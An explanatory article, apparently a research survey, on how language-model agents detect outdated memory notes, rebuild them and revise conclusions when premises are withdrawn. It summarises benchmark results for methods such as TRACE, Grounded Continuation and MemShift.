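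When the agent returns, TRACE looks for implicit changes before the agent acts on its old notes. A first pass pairs notes with events that might have undermined them, and a second decides whether each event makes the paired note unusable for the present task. In the home-city example, the first pass should pair "moved to San Francisco" with the Friday recommendation, and the second should reject the recommendation. TRACE also checks each note's source, date and permissions. If the remaining notes do not cover the agent's unfinished duties, TRACE makes the agent start over or blocks its return.

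On a benchmark of implicit changes, TRACE reached 52% overall accuracy with a Qwen model, compared with 30% for the best of five simpler methods. The corresponding scores were 89% and 70% with Gemini, and 54% and 27% with DeepSeek. Without the search for implicit changes, TRACE's score with Qwen fell to about 26%. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when new records explicitly replaced old ones.

TRACE can reject a note only if the first pass connects it with the right event, and an overly strict second pass can reject useful notes. In a smaller test with Qwen, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73% after the shortest absences to 43% after the longest. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. CUPMem, a method that updates the whole stored state whenever something changes, scored 81% in that test against TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

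### Checking whether a reply still has support

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a single long conversation. A language model translates each remark into operations such as "observe", "support" and "revise". An ordinary program uses these to maintain a map of what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. To check a proposed reply, the program finds the reply's claim on the map and traces everything that claim depends on. It flags the reply if any of those claims has been abandoned or if the reply has no entry on the map.

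When a premise is withdrawn, the program follows the links in the other direction. He and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the premise. In 64 test cases with the correct links supplied, following the whole chain found the right set of claims every time, while following it for only one step found the right set in 13. The search takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

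The map also helps a model answer questions, because the program can send it only the claims that still stand. In one test, GPT-4o reassessed a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. It got all seven right in 35% of cases with the map, compared with 24% when it searched the text. In long everyday conversations, the map helped when someone had revised a relevant premise but made no significant difference otherwise.

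The guarantee covers only the links on the map, and their quality depends on the Interpreter. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned exactly the right operations to 63% of the turns, while a small Qwen model did so for 29%. The program also doesn't check whether the premises justify the reply. If the Interpreter records "the user lives in San Francisco" as the support for recommending a restaurant in Sydney, the reply passes.

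### Noticing a change and getting the new answer right

An agent that finds an outdated note still has to replace it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two steps separately. It uses a generated year of e-mails, calendar entries and other records for an invented person, from which a memory derives 48 items. Most are facts that a model can read from the records, such as the person's home city, but six depend on the person's own definitions. For instance, the person might define an "important contact" as anyone with at least three one-off meetings in the last 60 days.

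Let *m* be the share of changed items whose change the memory misses, *r* the share of rebuilt items that are right, and *a* the share of the missed items that are right anyway. Then

accuracy on changed items = (1 − m) × r + m × a.

In one test, the researchers changed what terms such as "important contact" meant. A memory that never checked for changes (m = 1) got 7.5% of the changed definition items right. Another detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to derive the items again, but got only 6.7% right. Detecting changes improved accuracy only when the items were then recomputed reliably. With ordinary code in place of the model, accuracy was 100%.

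After the underlying records changed, the same model rebuilt 89% of simple facts correctly but only 16% of definition items. None of the four open models got more than 25% of the changed definition items right in any test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92% right when it saw every relevant record and 50% when it saw only a selection. Showing Qwen3.5-9B every record did not help, so the problem was its inability to work out the answer rather than a lack of evidence.

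Databases do the same task with views, which are stored query results. When a record changes, the database reruns the query, which always gives the same result for the same records. A language model has no fixed query, so it interprets the definition anew each time, often using only some of the records, and it can miscount records or overlook one. Setting the model to choose its most probable output makes its results more repeatable but does not ensure that they are correct. A rebuilt note may therefore differ from the old one even if nothing relevant has changed.

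A partial remedy is to have the model write a program once for each definition and run it whenever the records change. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote its own programs, the share of changed definition items rebuilt correctly rose from 16% to 74% after changes to the records, and from 7% to 69% after changes to the definitions. A faulty program repeats its mistake every time it runs, but a person can inspect and test the program.

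MemShift also shows a limit of recording sources. Some of the memories monitored only the records the model had cited when it wrote an item. These memories missed 17% of the changes after a revision of the records and 32% after a redefinition. Most of the misses involved records that did not exist when the model wrote the item. For example, if Dana has a third meeting next week, she becomes an important contact, although none of the cited records has changed. Doyle's OUT lists would help only if somebody had named the new meeting in advance.

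### Putting a new model under old notes

Notes written in ordinary language can remain usable after the model that wrote them is replaced. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model with one of the same size, a larger one or a smaller one, at least 97% of the previously correct answers stayed correct in each case. This corresponds to a low rate of negative flips, though the questions were much simpler than those used to test new model versions. Definition items accounted for 32 of the 41 failures but only an eighth of the memory. Across eight replacements, the new model's accuracy was at least as good a predictor of which items would survive as its agreement with the old model.

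When an agent's notes are moved, the records of their sources should move with them. Xu and colleagues exported a memory to a second program, which worked as well as the first when the export included these records. Without them, the second program detected none of the later changes.

### Withdrawing one reason for a conclusion

When a memory flags a note, the model still has to decide whether the conclusions based on it should stand. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests this within a conversation. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In a second version,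 another candidate scores highest, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

Park, Lim and Choi tried this with ten open models of 4 to 32 billion weights and adapted three existing reasoning tests in the same way. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with and without a brief written explanation before the second answer.

| Test | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Same, with reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with reasoning |
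|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Tracking changes in a story (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In three of the four tests, the models did worse when they should have kept their answer than when they should have changed it. The 93.1% score for changing it may also overstate their ability. A model that takes the withdrawal to mean that B is ruled out will choose the best of the others, which is right in every case where the answer should change. In some of the written explanations, the models did rule out the candidate in this way.

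This makes it hard to tell whether the models lost an inference. The scores and the rule were still in the conversation, so a model that could no longer infer B from them would show link loss without any change to its weights. But a model that misread the withdrawal was reasoning from a different premise. Researchers could test whether a model can draw the inference at all by asking the question with the scores alone, without mentioning priority. They could also check for a misreading by asking the model, after the withdrawal, whether B is still a candidate.

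Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on the candidate task raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in those cases from 17% to nearly 100% on that task. But across the five fine-tuned models, the average gain on the other three tests was only 2 to 6 points, so the models may mostly have learned the task's format.

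### The model still draws each inference

Storing facts and reasons outside the weights avoids much of the damage that fine-tuning does, because a note stays the same until somebody changes it. A program can also list the conclusions that a new fact puts in doubt, and a person can read why a note was stored.

A recorded link shows only that one note came from another. The model still has to decide whether new evidence replaces an old note, what a conclusion depends on and what should take its place. Small error rates compound when conclusions build on one another. If a model rebuilds each note correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a chain of five notes will be entirely correct only about 86% of the time.

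The record also doesn't ensure that a new model can still draw the same inference. Suppose the new model no longer infers that dinner in Sydney is impractical for a user who lives in San Francisco. PACMI would still flag the Friday recommendation, but the new model might write it again. The record does make this loss easier to find, because its premises can be used to compare the old and new models before the switch. Xu and colleagues' results suggest starting the comparison with notes that depend on a user's own definitions.
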